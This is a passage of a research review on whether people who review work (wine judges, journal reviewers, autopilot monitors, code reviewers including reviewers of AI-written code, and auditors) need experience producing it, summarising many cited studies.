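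Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the three glasses of the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. A judge who does this must be wrong at least once, whatever the wine deserved. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, so they may be more useful for rejecting bad wines than for choosing between good ones.

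In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson used weighted kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance. A judge whose repeated scores always agreed would get 1, and one whose scores agreed no more often than chance would get 0. Hodgson suggested 0.7 as the minimum for an expert. In both his own study and one by other researchers, fewer than 30% of the judges reached that score.

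Hodgson didn't compare the judges with beginners, so these results don't show that experience taught them nothing. The judges may also know more than their scores suggest. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a formula for each clinician, using the weight that clinician gave to each part of the test. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, apparently because it gave identical cases the same answer. A reviewer could also know what to look for and still be unreliable from one day to the next.

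### Scientific reviewers

Journals usually ask other researchers to review a paper before publishing it. Most of these reviewers still do research of their own, and they seldom learn what they missed. Studying them can therefore show how well people judge when they have experience of both producing and reviewing but little feedback on what they missed, though not what happens to people who stop producing.

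In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published papers about medical trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They recruited about 600 reviewers from the medical journal *BMJ*, who knew that the papers were part of a study. After reviewing the first paper, some attended a one-day workshop on appraising trials, some received a package to study at home, and the rest had no training.

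Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of only 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. On the second paper, two or three months after the training, the untrained group found an average of 2.13, the workshop group 2.96 and the home-study group 3.14. Even the best group missed about two-thirds of the errors. On the third paper, around six months after the training, the trained groups were only slightly ahead, and the difference could have been due to chance.

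Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. But this can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection noticed the biased randomisation, a planted flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments.

It is also unclear what the training changed. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. All the papers deserved to be rejected, and the main test counted the planted errors that reviewers found but not false alarms. The trained reviewers may have become better at telling faulty work from sound work, or just more willing to object. About four-fifths of the reviewers who answered thought the training would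 improve their reviews, but editors' ratings of the trained groups rose by less than the amount Schroter and colleagues had said in advance would matter. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch investigated whether reviewers improve with experience. Phil Davis (2011), in *That Certain Age*, describes their analysis of nearly 15,000 reviews that 1,500 people wrote for a journal of emergency medicine between 1994 and 2008. An editor had rated each review from one to five. Only 8% of the reviewers improved over time. The average score fell by 0.04 points a year, and even the best reviewers' scores fell by 0.03. The journal's overall standard stayed the same because new reviewers arrived with higher scores than the ones who left.

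This decline is small. At 0.04 points a year, a reviewer would take 25 years to fall by one point. A lack of feedback also can't easily explain it, because that would stop reviewers from improving but wouldn't obviously make them worse. Callaham and McCulloch suggest declining mental abilities or a loss of motivation as reviewers take on other responsibilities. Davis finds motivation more convincing, and it seems the more likely cause over 14 years or less. Science News' *Peer review* notes that reviewing a single paper may take five or more hours of unpaid work.

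The ratings may not measure how well people find errors. One reader who replied to Davis argued that an experienced researcher who correctly dismissed a bad paper in two lines would get a low score for not helping the author. Another said older reviewers are simply kinder, which would be a change of criterion. Callaham and McCulloch's results are therefore good evidence that experience alone doesn't lead to more highly rated reviews, but weak evidence that experienced reviewers get worse at spotting flaws.

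*Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two randomised trials at the same journal, neither of which found any benefit from giving reviewers feedback. Feedback should have helped if the lack of it was what stopped reviewers from improving. In the first trial, which had enough data on 35 reviewers with poor or middling ratings, the average rating fell by 0.13 points among those who received feedback and rose by 0.16 among the others. In the second, which involved 95 reviewers and used fuller, more supportive feedback, ratings rose by 0.06 points with feedback and by 0.12 without it.

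These results count against the idea that any feedback will do, but they hardly test the feedback explanation. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, the feedback was a copy of the editor's rating. A reviewer who learns that their report scored two out of five still doesn't know which errors they missed. The comparison groups also received the other reviewers' reports and the editor's decision letter, from which they could learn more about what they had missed than from a rating. Reviewers also had little practice to learn from, averaging about five reviews each in the first trial and between three and four in the second. The novices who learned to recognise broken hips had at least 200 corrected examples. To give scientific reviewers comparable practice, an editor would have to know which errors were in each paper, which is rarely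 possible unless somebody has planted them.

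## Watching a process versus controlling it

Pilots get feedback from every movement of the controls when they fly by hand, and much less when they watch an autopilot. In February 1985 an engine lost power on a China Airlines 747 over the Pacific. The crew noticed the power loss, but the autopilot kept the wings level by steering against the uneven thrust. When the captain switched it off, the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control and landed safely in San Francisco. Investigators concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control.

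The captain was an experienced pilot who had lost touch with what his plane was doing. Another pilot might have failed because he had never learned to handle uneven thrust, or had forgotten how. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists loss of awareness and decay of manual skill as separate effects of removing people from control. A skilled person who is out of touch can catch up by studying the current situation, but someone who lacks the skill needs training or practice.

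A person can be slower to notice a fault because they lack skill or for another reason. Only a lack of skill bears on whether reviewers need experience producing the work, and an experiment that simply compares people controlling a machine with people watching it can't tell which problem caused the delay.

### Controlling first and watching afterwards

Kessel and Wickens (1978), in *The Internal Model*, found a way to separate them. They asked 18 male students to use a hand control to keep a cursor on a target that wandered around a screen, while random disturbances pushed the cursor about. From time to time, the control began to affect the cursor's acceleration more and its speed less, so the students had to steer further ahead. They pressed a trigger when they noticed such a change. If they missed it, the cursor went back to normal after six seconds.

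In the watching condition, a simulated autopilot steered the cursor and the student only had to detect the changes. Each student took part for six days, in two three-day blocks, each with one day of training and two of testing.

| Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 | Detection in days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Watched | Better than people watching for the first time |
| Watched | Controlled | Better than people controlling for the first time, but only on the first test day |
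| Watched | Watched | No reliable improvement over people watching for the first time |

Kessel and Wickens measured how quickly and accurately students detected the changes. They scored accuracy from 0.5 for guessing to 1, the same scale as in the mammogram readers' test. For a combined score, they multiplied accuracy by ten and subtracted the average response time in seconds. A student with an accuracy of 0.9 and an average response time of three seconds would score 6.

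In the first three days, the students who controlled the cursor detected changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. This could have been because being in control helped them at that moment, because they were learning more, or both. In the second block, students who had controlled the cursor and now only watched did better than people watching for the first time. Everyone in this comparison was watching, so the difference can't have come from being in control at that moment.

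The group that watched throughout had also spent three days with the equipment and did not reliably improve, so familiarity with the equipment probably does not explain the former controllers' advantage. Being in control also helped at the time. In the second block, students who were controlling the cursor still did better than those who were watching after three days of controlling it. Earlier watching gave people at most a brief head start when they took over the controls.

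This is good evidence for the advantage claim, but each group had only six people, and six people failing to improve is weak evidence that watching teaches nothing. The result also fits poorly with an earlier study, Wickens and Kessel (1977), *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, in which the same five people both controlled and watched. Their experience of controlling should have made them better watchers, yet Kessel and Wickens note that they did almost exactly as well at watching as the later students who had never controlled the cursor.

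The experiment doesn't support the acquisition claim, since people who had only watched could still detect changes. It also gives no sign that the ability fades once people stop controlling the process. The former controllers improved between their two days of testing as watchers, though a few days is too short to show much forgetting.

### What controlling may teach

Kessel and Wickens explain their results by saying that people build an *internal model* of a system, a set of expectations about how it will respond, and detect a fault when the system does something they didn't expect. Wickens and Kessel argue that a person who is steering knows what they have just done and can tell whether the cursor responded as it should. A watcher who sees the cursor swerve may not know whether the autopilot steered it there or a disturbance pushed it.

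People controlling the process can also feel a change through their hands. When the cursor starts to respond differently, they adjust their movements, and they may notice the adjustment before they see anything wrong on the screen. If they suspect a change, they can nudge the control and see how the cursor responds.

Once the autopilot was steering, the former controllers could no longer feel the control, so they must have learned something that helped them when they were only watching. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, report that watchers who had controlled the system before relied on different perceptual cues from those who had not. Controlling the cursor may have taught them what to look for. A teacher might be able to point out the same cues, as the instruction sheet did for novice chick sexers,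 but none of the three groups was taught this way.

Feedback on detection doesn't explain the difference either, because everyone found out after each trial how well they had done. But only the people controlling the cursor could see how it responded to their movements, and that may be the kind of feedback that matters.

The importance of touch is less certain. *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of this research for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a follow-up experiment in which Kessel and Wickens removed the resistance from the joystick (Gawron, 2019). They expected people to get worse at detecting changes, but people did not. However, people could still sense the position of their arm, so the experiment removed only some of what they could feel.

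### When watching works better

Other researchers have found that people detect faults better when they are only watching. In *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots fly simulated landings in poor visibility. The pilots steered the plane both vertically and sideways, in only one of these directions, or in neither, and the autopilot handled the rest. They noticed a failure significantly faster in a direction the autopilot was controlling. According to Gawron, the only failures they missed were in directions they were controlling by hand.

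All the participants were trained pilots, so the experiment shows the effect of their current role. It doesn't show that someone who had never flown would be as good at watching, and it doesn't conflict with the finding that controlling a system first makes people better at watching it later.

The results still conflict on whether being in control helps someone notice a fault at the time, perhaps partly because the studies used different kinds of fault. The failures in Ephrath and Curry's study pushed the plane off its path, which a pilot could see on the instruments. In the cursor experiments, the fault was a change in how the system responded, which the person steering it can notice more easily.

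How quickly watchers detect a fault also depends on whether the controller masks its effects. Wickens and Kessel describe an experiment by Laurence Young in which watchers took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change. These watchers saw the screen of a person who was adapting to the change, which corrected some of its effects. Ephrath's autopilot did not adapt, so its watchers could see more of the fault's effects.

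Workload is another possible reason. Ephrath and Curry found that pilots' workload was highest when they flew by hand and lowest when the autopilot was fully in charge. A busy pilot has less attention to spare for other instruments. William Rouse suggested, in a passage quoted by Gawron, that controlling helps people detect faults if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Otherwise, it only adds to their workload. Gawron finds this a plausible way to reconcile the experiments.

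But workload can't be the whole explanation. Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from the effect of the pilot's role and found that the role mattered most. Kessel and Wickens gave their students a second task to do with the other hand. It hurt the controllers more than the watchers, but the controllers were still better at detecting changes.

People may also stop paying attention to a machine they trust. In an experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues that Gawron describes, people did two tasks by hand and either checked an engine for faults themselves or watched a machine check it. They detected 70% of the faults when they did the checking, even though they had more to do, and less than 40% when the machine did it.

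### Icing and engine failure

A recent experiment shows that the difference between watching and controlling depends heavily on the fault. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) put 20 airline and commercial pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine plane. Each pilot experienced two faults, a gradual engine failure and a build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on.

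The pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the engine failure, whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. Flying by hand, most noticed it from the plane's movement. On autopilot, most saw the drop in engine pressure on an instrument, perhaps because they had more time to look. No instrument showed the icing directly, and pilots noticed it after an average of 70 seconds by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Eight pilots on autopilot noticed a problem only when the plane began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues think those two had been correcting for the ice without realising it, so controlling a process can also make a fault harder to notice.

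The autopilot moved the control column as it steered. Pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds sooner, on average, than those who didn't. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more alert ones may have been more likely to hold the column. But the result suggests that a watcher can get some of the benefits of control from the same cues.

Detecting the problem did not always lead to the right diagnosis. All the pilots correctly diagnosed the engine failure, but only six named icing as a plausible cause of the other problem. Many suspected a jammed control or shifted cargo.

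### Sharing control

A person can share a task with a computer instead of doing all of it or only watching. Kaber and Endsley divided a task into monitoring, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out, and created ten ways of sharing these jobs between a person and a computer. Thirty students tried to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. They removed the most when they made the plans and the computer helped to carry them out, and fewer when the computer also helped with the planning.

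This resembles a programmer who decides how a program should work and asks AI to write it. The programmer still practises some parts of production, and may know more about the result than someone who sees only the finished code. But the number of boxes removed measures how well the person and computer worked together, not how well the person could spot the computer's mistakes.

There is better evidence that keeping some control helps people understand what is happening. In a navigation task, people who understood the situation less well were slower to decide after the expert system advising them failed, and how much control they had kept made a large difference to their understanding. Those who kept some control probably understood more because they had been working out the situation for themselves and not just receiving the system's conclusions. However, Jamieson and Skraaning warn that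 findings from artificial tasks like these may not predict what operators do in complex workplaces.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) makes the classic argument that automation undermines the skills people need to supervise it. Designers automate a factory process because they think a machine will control it better than a person, then leave the person to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. The operator gets little practice at controlling the process, but has to do it in the situations that are hardest to handle.

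Bainbridge distinguishes an operator's long-term knowledge from "working storage", her term for the operator's current understanding of what the process is doing. Operators who control a process by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this understanding. Long-term knowledge takes much longer to acquire. She argues that it develops only through use and feedback, and that people find it harder to recall if they seldom use it. These claims are close to the premises that knowledge comes only from producing and that it fades without use.

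She worried that the operators of her day relied on skills from years of manual control, which the next generation would not have. Firms that now rely on experienced programmers to review AI's code could face the same problem. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, if that was impractical, having them practise on a simulator.

Bainbridge's case is strongest for taking over from the machine, which is closer to repairing work than to finding its faults. She says a person who only monitors the machine has to know how the process should behave, but thinks special training or displays could provide this knowledge. She offers little direct evidence that former operators lose their skills. Casner (2014) found that airline pilots' manual skills were mostly intact even when they seldom practised them, though the pilots had more trouble with the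 mental work of flying.

She adds that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work. Operators of the best automated systems may therefore need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a similar "automation conundrum", in which more reliable machines leave people less aware of the situation and less able to take over. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who approves hundreds of sound programs between faults may fall out of practice more easily than one who corrects ten faulty programs a day.

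### Finished work keeps still

A student in the cursor experiment had six seconds to notice a change, and a pilot can't pause the plane to think. A code reviewer can usually read a suspicious line again, run the program with different inputs or ask a colleague. Much of the advantage of being in control at the time may therefore disappear when people review finished work. A reviewer who is unfamiliar with a program can spend an hour studying it, as Bainbridge's operators did before their shift, if the firm allows the time.

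The advantage the former controllers kept is more relevant to reviewers, but it may not carry over to written work. They had learned how a moving cursor responds to steering, which is hard to see by watching an autopilot. Someone who didn't write a program can still read all of its text, change a line and see what happens.

The students were also beginners who had controlled the system for only three days. Their results suggest that some practice at producing work could help a new reviewer, but the results can't show how much a programmer with twenty years' experience would lose by giving it up.

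## Code review: writing experience, reviewing experience and familiarity

Many software teams ask a second programmer to check each change before it joins the shared program. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes the usual steps. The programmer who wrote the change submits it, often as a *pull request*, with a description of what it does. Each reviewer compares the new code with the old, usually without running it, and comments on particular lines. The reviewer then accepts the change, rejects it or asks for more work. If more work is needed, the programmer revises the change and the review starts again.

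Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) cite research showing that reviewers often concentrate on making code easier to maintain, for example by asking for a clearer name. Because many comments are about maintainability, their number is a poor measure of how well a reviewer finds faults.

The kind of comment a reviewer makes seems to depend on their experience. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people who had written and reviewed little code tended to comment on trivial matters such as layout, while experienced reviewers were more likely to find serious faults. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer who had written about a third of the changes to part of a program noticed that a missing value would crash it. In another, a reviewer with almost no history in the code suggested replacing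 a semicolon with a full stop.

Lin and colleagues also trained an AI model to write review comments, giving more weight to examples from experienced reviewers. It identified 129% more functional faults than an earlier model that was trained with equal weight on all reviewers' examples. This suggests that the experienced reviewers' comments contained more about faults, but it doesn't show whether those reviewers had learned to find faults by writing code or by reviewing it.

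### Three kinds of experience

An "experienced" reviewer may be a skilled programmer in general, have written some of the code under review, or have reviewed earlier changes to it. Suppose a programmer with twenty years' experience joins a new team. She may spot a badly written loop at once, but she doesn't know that the payments code stores every amount in pence. A colleague who has reviewed that code for a year may know this without having written any of it.

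The LISP experiments were about general skill, and so is most of the worry about programmers who stop writing code. But these programmers also become less familiar with the particular program as other people or machines replace the parts they wrote. If they start to miss faults, they may have forgotten how to program, or they may just not know the new code. Reviewing could plausibly teach them the new code even if it did nothing for their general skill.

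### Authors and reviewers of the same code

Thongtanunam and colleagues distinguished writing a piece of code from reviewing it. They studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and four of OpenStack, which runs cloud computing services. They treated each directory of code as a module and kept only modules where every change had been reviewed.

For each module, the researchers calculated what share of the changes each person had written in the six months before the release, and what share of the reviewing each person had done. If four people reviewed a change, each got credit for a quarter of it. Anyone above 5% counted as a major author or a major reviewer. They then looked for modules that needed bug fixes in the two months after the release.

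Between 67% and 86% of a module's contributors had only reviewed changes to it. Many of these reviewers were senior, with 18–50% on the projects' lists of core developers. The table shows which groups of contributors were more common in modules that were later found to have defects.

| Wrote more than 5% of changes | Did more than 5% of reviewing | Where these people made up a larger share of contributors |
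|---|---|---|
| No | No | Defective modules, in all six releases |
| No | Yes | Sound modules, in all six releases |
| Yes | No | Defective modules in both Qt releases, sound modules in one OpenStack release, no clear difference in the other three |
| Yes | Yes | Sound modules in five releases, no clear difference in the other |

After adjusting for factors such as a module's size and how much it had changed, Thongtanunam and colleagues found that modules with a larger share of people who had written and reviewed little tended to have more defects in five of the six releases. Modules with a larger share of people who had reviewed a lot but written little tended to have fewer defects in four releases.

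In this study, modules did at least as well with people who mainly reviewed them as with people who mainly wrote them. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers need to have written the code they review, but not against the acquisition claim, because these reviewers had probably written plenty of other code. The study also compared modules, so we can't tell whether any particular reviewer caught more faults than an author would have.

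The 5% cut-off is also a problem because it doesn't account for the number of contributors. The average share is 20% in a module with five contributors but 2% in a module with fifty, so most of the fifty must fall below the cut-off. Thongtanunam and colleagues left the number of contributors out of their statistical model because it was so closely related to the groups in the table. Part of their result may therefore be that code has more defects when many people each change a little of it.

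Results from studies of this kind have also been unstable. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalysed an earlier study of reviewing and defects in Qt, then applied its methods to Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effects of reviewing changed from one release to the next and depended on which other variables the researchers included. Models with no measures of reviewing predicted defects as well or better. The earlier study used different measures from Thongtanunam and colleagues, so the reanalysis doesn't refute their result, but it is a good reason not to rely on that result too heavily.

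### Missed bugs at Mozilla

In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015) examined 28,127 individual reviews of changes made in 2013 to the code of Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. They took the lines that each later bug fix had removed, found the change that had introduced those lines, and counted its review as having missed a bug.

By this measure, 54% of the reviews missed at least one bug. The figure is rough because Mozilla's records don't distinguish bug reports from requests for new features, so a line that someone later replaced to add a feature could count as a missed bug. But the method also overlooks bugs that programmers fixed only by adding lines.

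Reviewers who had completed more reviews missed fewer bugs, but the effect was small. Kononenko and colleagues' figures imply that the share of reviews that miss bugs would be about 3 percentage points lower for a reviewer with ten times as many past reviews, or about 9 points lower for the Android version of Firefox. A code change ten times as large would raise that share by about 23 points. Reviewers with more requests waiting missed more bugs.

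Familiarity with the particular module didn't clearly help reviewers catch bugs. For most of the code, the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of overall reviewing experience because the two overlapped too much. They could separate them in Firefox for Android, where people who had reviewed more of that module missed slightly more bugs than others with the same overall experience, perhaps because they received harder changes.

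These results fit the idea that people get better at reviewing by reviewing, but they are weak evidence for it, since developers may send more work to reviewers who were good from the start. The researchers also didn't measure how much code the reviewers had written. "Writer experience" in their analysis means the experience of whoever wrote the change. Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey surveyed 88 Mozilla developers for *Code Review Quality* (2016), and Lin and colleagues report that the developers agreed almost unanimously that a reviewer's experience affects the quality of a review.

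### Planted defects

Experimenters can be sure which bugs a reviewer missed if they plant the bugs themselves. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change to five short Java files, without telling them that two of the files contained a fault.

One fault was in a shop's discounts. According to the description in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the program checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other was a missing instruction in a list of shipping costs, so after multiplying the cost of a British order by 1.27, the program went on to the next line and doubled it.

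The researchers wrote the code for the study, so no reviewer already knew it. They varied only whether each faulty file came first or last. The odds of finding the discount fault were 64% lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers would find it in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the shipping fault.

The same person can therefore review the same line better or worse depending on where it appears. Developers also spent less time looking at the last file than at the first, so attention is a likely cause. A firm whose reviewers start to miss faults should check whether they are reading larger changes before concluding that they have lost skill.

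Reviewers also differ in ways that have little to do with practice. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Baum and others in which people with better working memory (the ability to hold information in mind during a task) were better at finding faults spread across several places in the code. The link was weak for other faults. This makes sense, because a reviewer can see the discount fault by comparing one line with the description above it, but to find a fault that involves three files, they have to remember the first while reading the third.

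Neither result shows how much years of programming help. To test that, researchers would have to give the same faulty code to people with different amounts of programming and reviewing experience, and count both the faults they find and the false alarms they raise. Years alone would be a crude measure, since a programmer with a long career may have done little programming in recent years.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

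AI has changed how much code people review and who, if anyone, already knows that code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they had doubled it, and the company labelled about 90% of code changes as written by AI.

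| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes where a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of changes per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This looks more like a change of habit than a loss of skill. Reviewers with twice as much to review have less time for each change, and an AI tool may already have made the comment they would have made.

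Coarse measures showed no sign of lower quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects. The fault in Java's binary search took about nine years to break someone's program, so a few months without failures are weak evidence that code has no subtle faults.

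Human review hasn't declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for much of it.

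Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who compared reviewing now with reviewing before AI, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. 40% reported an increase in subtly incorrect code, and 26% reported a decrease. 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain their own changes, while 26% said they met them less often.

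The last result matters to anyone who treats authorship as a sign of knowledge. In Thongtanunam and colleagues' study, a major author had at least written the code. A developer who submits an AI agent's code could have the same share of changes on record without having read them. Reviewing may then be the only way anyone on the team gets to know the code, and people at the company He and colleagues studied were doing less of it per change.

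It isn't clear how well reviewing still helps people keep up with the codebase. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 43% agreed that it had become less useful for this and 38% disagreed. A larger share, 50%, thought it had become less useful for learning new ways to write code, while 28% disagreed.

Kerner reports further results from the survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code. However, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if firms think their reviewers are struggling. People's confidence is also a poor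 measure of how many faults they catch, as Kahneman and Klein found with other experts.

AI also lets people take on work they have never done. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% of the answers described work that had been out of reach, often because the developer lacked the skills or knowledge. Someone who ships a program in an unfamiliar language has to judge it without having written anything like it, the situation the acquisition claim is about. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge, but their survey didn't test anyone's judgement.

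None of these studies planted faults in AI-written code and compared how well people with different experience found them. None followed programmers who stopped writing code but kept reviewing it, so they don't show whether such people get worse at reviewing. Newman and colleagues note that very little is known about reviewers who started after AI arrived. Only 209 of their respondents (8%) had never reviewed code without it.

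### Whether people still need to read every line

Some programmers think people should stop reading code. Newman and colleagues quote the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." On this view, people should decide what a program must do and let automated tests and AI reviewers check that it does. If that works, it hardly matters whether human reviewers lose the ability to spot a bad line, just as few programmers now need to check the machine instructions their code turns into. By contrast, Debian, which maintains a free operating system, requires a person to review every change, partly for security and partly so that someone is responsible for it.

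The case for giving up line-by-line reading is strongest for familiar kinds of bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude caught all five textbook bugs every time, including one in a binary search. People add little by looking for such bugs if a machine reliably finds them first.

The models did worse when finding the bug required knowledge of the business the program served. Four models from three model families reviewed five such functions without any description of the code's purpose, and their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. In an earlier test, a function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. All five AI reviews flagged something else and passed the function as correct. The experiments date from March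 2026 and newer models may do better, but even a more capable model can't check code against a rule it hasn't been given.

Tests have the same limit, because someone has to think of the case that would expose the fault, as with binary search. One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but spoiled the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after accepting it. A reviewer might have caught this by knowing how people use the mail program, which is closer to the knowledge of Aristotle's householder than to that of the builder.

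People may therefore stop reading every line but still have to judge whether a program does what its users need. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards questions such as a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. Judging a design may take less practice at writing code than spotting a bad line, since much of the judgement concerns the users and the business. But it could take more if programmers learn which designs cause trouble by maintaining their own.

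## Auditing: knowledge of errors and knowledge of the accounts

Audit firms have depended on reviewing for much longer than software teams have. A company's accountants prepare its accounts, which show what it earned, owns and owes. Auditors from an outside firm then check the accounts for *misstatements*, which are amounts, descriptions or omissions that break the accounting rules. For example, a furniture maker might ship a £50,000 order in January but record the sale in the previous December, making last year's sales £50,000 too high. Auditors look mainly for misstatements large enough to affect the decisions of investors, lenders and others who rely on the accounts.

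Auditors also review each other's work. A junior, or staff auditor, might compare a sample of recorded sales with delivery notes and write up the test in a *working paper*. A senior auditor reviews the paper, and a manager may then review it too. Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Research Summary 13*, report that audit managers spend more than half their time on these reviews.

Production therefore means two things in auditing. One is producing accounts by keeping a company's books. Many auditors have never done this for a living, so how well they check accounts is evidence about the acquisition claim. The other is producing working papers by carrying out the tests. Managers typically did this as juniors and then stopped, so how well they check working papers is evidence about the maintenance claim.

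### Knowing which errors to expect

Suppose a chain of shops reports that its profit margin rose from 30% to 36%, although its prices and costs hardly changed. An auditor has to think of errors that could explain this. Someone may have counted part of the stock twice, or left December's purchases out of the books. It helps to know that both errors are possible and which is more common.

Libby and Frederick studied this kind of knowledge in *Experience and the Ability to Explain Audit Findings* (1990). Bonner, Libby and Nelson report in *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience* (1997) that when auditors suggested explanations for an odd figure, they most often named the errors they thought were most common.

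Experienced auditors also know of more errors. Tubbs (1992), in *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge*, gave 95 people at four levels of experience 15 minutes to list errors that a typical wholesaler or manufacturer might make in recording sales, customers' debts and cash received. People with more auditing experience listed more errors, including more unusual ones, and fewer incorrect items. Listing errors is easier than finding one in the accounts, but a reviewer who has never thought of an error is unlikely to look for it, as happened with binary search.

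Auditors can learn how common errors are without keeping a company's books. Bonner and colleagues list four sources of this knowledge: an auditor's own audits, comments from superiors, conversations with colleagues about other audits, and training cases. An auditor who checks many companies may well see a wider range of errors than a bookkeeper who works for one. The premise that knowledge comes only from producing the work therefore looks false for this part of judging.

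People learn more from experience when they already know what kinds of error there are. Bonner and colleagues taught novices to group accounting errors either by the type of transaction or by the audit objective the error violates. The novices then saw a series of errors, some more often than others, and estimated how common each group was. Their estimates were more accurate for the grouping they had learned beforehand. Explaining the other grouping afterwards did not make up the difference. A firm could therefore help new reviewers learn from their cases by teaching them the main kinds of error first.

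Years of service are a poor measure of what an auditor knows. In *Determinants of Auditor Expertise*, Bonner and Lewis (1990) tested auditors on several audit tasks. The more experienced auditors did better on average, but they found that specific knowledge and innate ability explained the differences between people better than general experience did. For example, an auditor with twenty years' experience who has never examined a pension fund may know less about the errors likely to occur in one than a colleague who has audited pension funds for two years.

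Knowledge of an industry also seems to help auditors find errors, and an auditor can specialise in banks, for example, without ever having worked in one. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) reports that reviewers of working papers in experiments rarely find more than half of the planted errors. But it also reports that industry specialists found 75% of the errors common in their industry in one experiment, from *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002).

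Auditors who once kept a company's books might still have an advantage, but the evidence is indirect. Vera-Munoz, Kinney and Bonner (2001) found that accountants benefited from experience in the same area as the task, while more experience in public accounting, the branch of the profession that includes auditing, did not help. This is consistent with former bookkeepers having an advantage, but it doesn't show that they find more misstatements.

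### Which rank finds which errors

Researchers divide the errors in working papers into two kinds. A *mechanical* error is a wrong calculation, a number copied incorrectly or some other slip that takes little judgement to recognise. For instance, a junior may reverse the two sides of an entry when proposing a correction to the accounts. A *conceptual* error is a misapplied test or a misunderstood result. For instance, a junior might check what a company paid for an investment, then sign a statement that the investment's year-end value is correct, although even a correct purchase price does not show what the investment was worth at the end of the year.

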